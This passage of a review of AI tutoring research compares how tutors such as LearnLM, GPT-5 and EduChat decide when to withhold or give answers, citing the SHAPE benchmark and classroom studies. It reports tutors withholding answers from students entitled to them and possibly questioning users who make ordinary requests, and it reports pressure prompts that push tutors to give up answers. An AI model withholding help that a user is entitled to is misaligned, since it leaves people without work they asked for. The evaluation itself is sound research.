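| Staying on topic | 21% | 10% |
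| Clarity | 16% | 20% |
| Amount of information | 20% | 25% |
| Style of conversation | 32% | 36% |

The first three differences are much larger than the last three, which could easily be due to chance. People who preferred LearnLM often cited teaching behavior that Google had trained it to show. Those who didn't gave more varied reasons. One called LearnLM "a bit patronizing", and another praised a rival because it "gave me everything I needed when I asked". The complaint that LearnLM was too reticent was about both poor teaching and an unmet request.

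The learners also rated each tutor separately. They gave LearnLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude similar ratings for increasing their interest in the topic, for warmth and competence, and for whether they would use the tutor again. They were more inclined to reuse tutors that seemed warmer and more competent. So the training didn't noticeably change how appealing these learners found the tutor. But they were professionals acting out a scenario, and a teenager with homework due the next morning might well be less patient.

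### Knowing when to answer

A good tutor should be able to switch between guiding and answering. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, test this with a map of 211 concepts in linear algebra, in which arrows lead from each concept to those that depend on it. For a question q, let Req(q) be all the concepts needed to solve it, including everything they depend on, and let s be the set of concepts the student has mastered. The tutor may give the solution only if

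Req(q) ⊆ s,

which means that the student has mastered everything the question requires. If any concept is missing, the tutor should ask about one that the student is ready to learn. For example, a student who knows neither determinants nor eigenvalues should get a question about determinants first, because finding eigenvalues usually requires them.

SHAPE pairs 1,786 problems with simulated states of student knowledge, making 9,087 combinations. Its "safety" score is how often the tutor withholds the solution from students who lack a concept, and its "helpfulness" score is how often the tutor gives the solution to students who lack none of the concepts. The benchmark also includes prompts designed to extract the answer, which either forbid the tutor to refuse or ask it to play a role. The last column below gives the safety score under whichever type of prompt extracted the answer more often.

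| Model | Withheld when it should | Answered when it should | Withheld under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 99% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| EduChat-8B | 22% | 85% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 58% | 2% |
| EduChat-32B | 89% | 21% | 6% |
| SocraticLM | 5% | 98% | 2% |

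A tutor that ignores what the student knows gives everyone the answer equally often, so its first two scores add up to about 100. SocraticLM's add up to 103, and the two EduChat models' add up to 107 and 110, so these fine-tuned tutors hardly took the student's knowledge into account. SocraticLM nearly always gave the answer, while the larger EduChat model nearly always withheld it, even from students who had nothing left to learn for that question. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had totals above 190 with only a prompt or a study mode.

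EduChat was built on Qwen3, and the original Qwen3 models scored higher, at 137 for the 8B version and 122 for the 32B version. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the smaller model worse at deciding when to answer, but the difference for the larger one could be due to chance. Judging by the percentages, the fine-tuned tutors were tested on only about 200 cases, a third as many as the general models.

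The small sample matters most for SHAPE's third score, which measures how often a tutor that withheld the answer asked about a missing concept. SocraticLM scored 86%, but it withheld the answer so rarely that the figure comes from about seven replies. The prompt may also have caused it to give the answer so often. The released model uses one prompt for solving and another for teaching, and in TutorRL's tests it leaked the answer in only 40% of conversations.

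Google has said that it built LearnLM into Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores show that a model with teaching data in its post-training can still answer directly when that is appropriate, but two rivals did about as well, so the scores aren't evidence that the teaching data helped. The model also gave almost everyone the solution under pressure.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues address this by taking the decision away from the model. Their system looks up the question's concepts on the map, checks them against the student's record, and then tells the model whether to teach or solve. It resisted pressure much better and still answered almost every student who was entitled to an answer. These results were partly to be expected, because the test uses the same kind of map to define the right behavior.

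The definition is debatable. A student who can multiply, add and subtract has mastered the concepts in Julie's problem, so SHAPE would let the tutor give the answer, 42. Many teachers would object, since practice is meant for students who have learned the concepts but aren't yet fluent. SHAPE's helpfulness score also counts any attempt at a solution, with correctness recorded separately. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether tutors can adapt to a stated rule than of whether they know what a student needs.

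### What withholding achieves

Withholding an answer is easier to justify if the student learns more as a result. In a preregistered experiment, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared a Socratic language-model tutor, which responded to mistakes with diagnostic questions, with versions that only gave explanations. Students with the Socratic version reached the right answer after 64% of their errors.

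On new questions about the material they had practiced, these students scored nine percentage points higher than the others (p = 0.048). The researchers had predicted no benefit, which makes it less likely that they went looking for one, but the result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The advantage is worthwhile but modest, and it did not extend to a harder challenge question or to a topic the session hadn't taught, where the groups did about equally well.

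Observational evidence is weaker still. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) rated how directly a model helped in 14,637 replies to 203 students in a university AI course. More than 95% of the replies explained or solved the problem for the student. The level of help added little to predictions of exam results that already included earlier grades and the students' behavior in the chats. But almost every student got so much direct help that there was little variation to study, so this result doesn't show that direct help is harmless.

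In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared 9,490 chats from benchmarks and real deployments. Real students took up a tutor's scaffolding much less often than benchmarks imply, and often ignored it to pursue their own goals. The researchers argue that this isn't necessarily bad for learning. A student who ignores a guiding question because they only need to confirm one step may be using the tutor sensibly. A tutor trained only to withhold answers will serve some of these students badly.

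### Ordinary requests

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics, and nearly all of it concerns tutoring. The TutorRL paper adds MMLU, but neither it nor the Eduardo paper reports tests of writing, coding or everyday requests. SHAPE includes none of the tutors trained by reinforcement learning against a simulated student. So it is unclear whether TutorRL or Eduardo would still write a cover letter when asked, or would first ask the user guiding questions.

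One result suggests that the new behavior could be hard to switch off. Macina and colleagues compared the mix of teaching moves that Eduardo-27B and its base model used with and without a detailed tutoring prompt. The prompt changed the base model's mix a great deal and Eduardo's very little. Macina and colleagues present this as a strength, because Eduardo tutors well without elaborate instructions, but it could be a drawback for a teacher who wants a different style.

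But Eduardo's mix was already close to the one described in the prompt, so there was less to change. A more revealing test would be to prompt Eduardo to do the opposite and explain a solution in full. LearnLM's training is meant to provide this flexibility by tying the teaching style to the system instruction, but Google hasn't published a test of how LearnLM behaves without one.

A developer could easily test whether tutor training reduces general helpfulness by sending a few hundred ordinary requests to a tutor and its base model, with no tutoring prompt, and counting how often each completes the task. Repeating the test with the tutoring prompt, and including requests from students who only want to check a finished answer, would show whether the tutor still helps directly when teaching is unwanted. For a school that plans to use one model for everything, these results would matter more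 than a difference of one or two points on MATH500.
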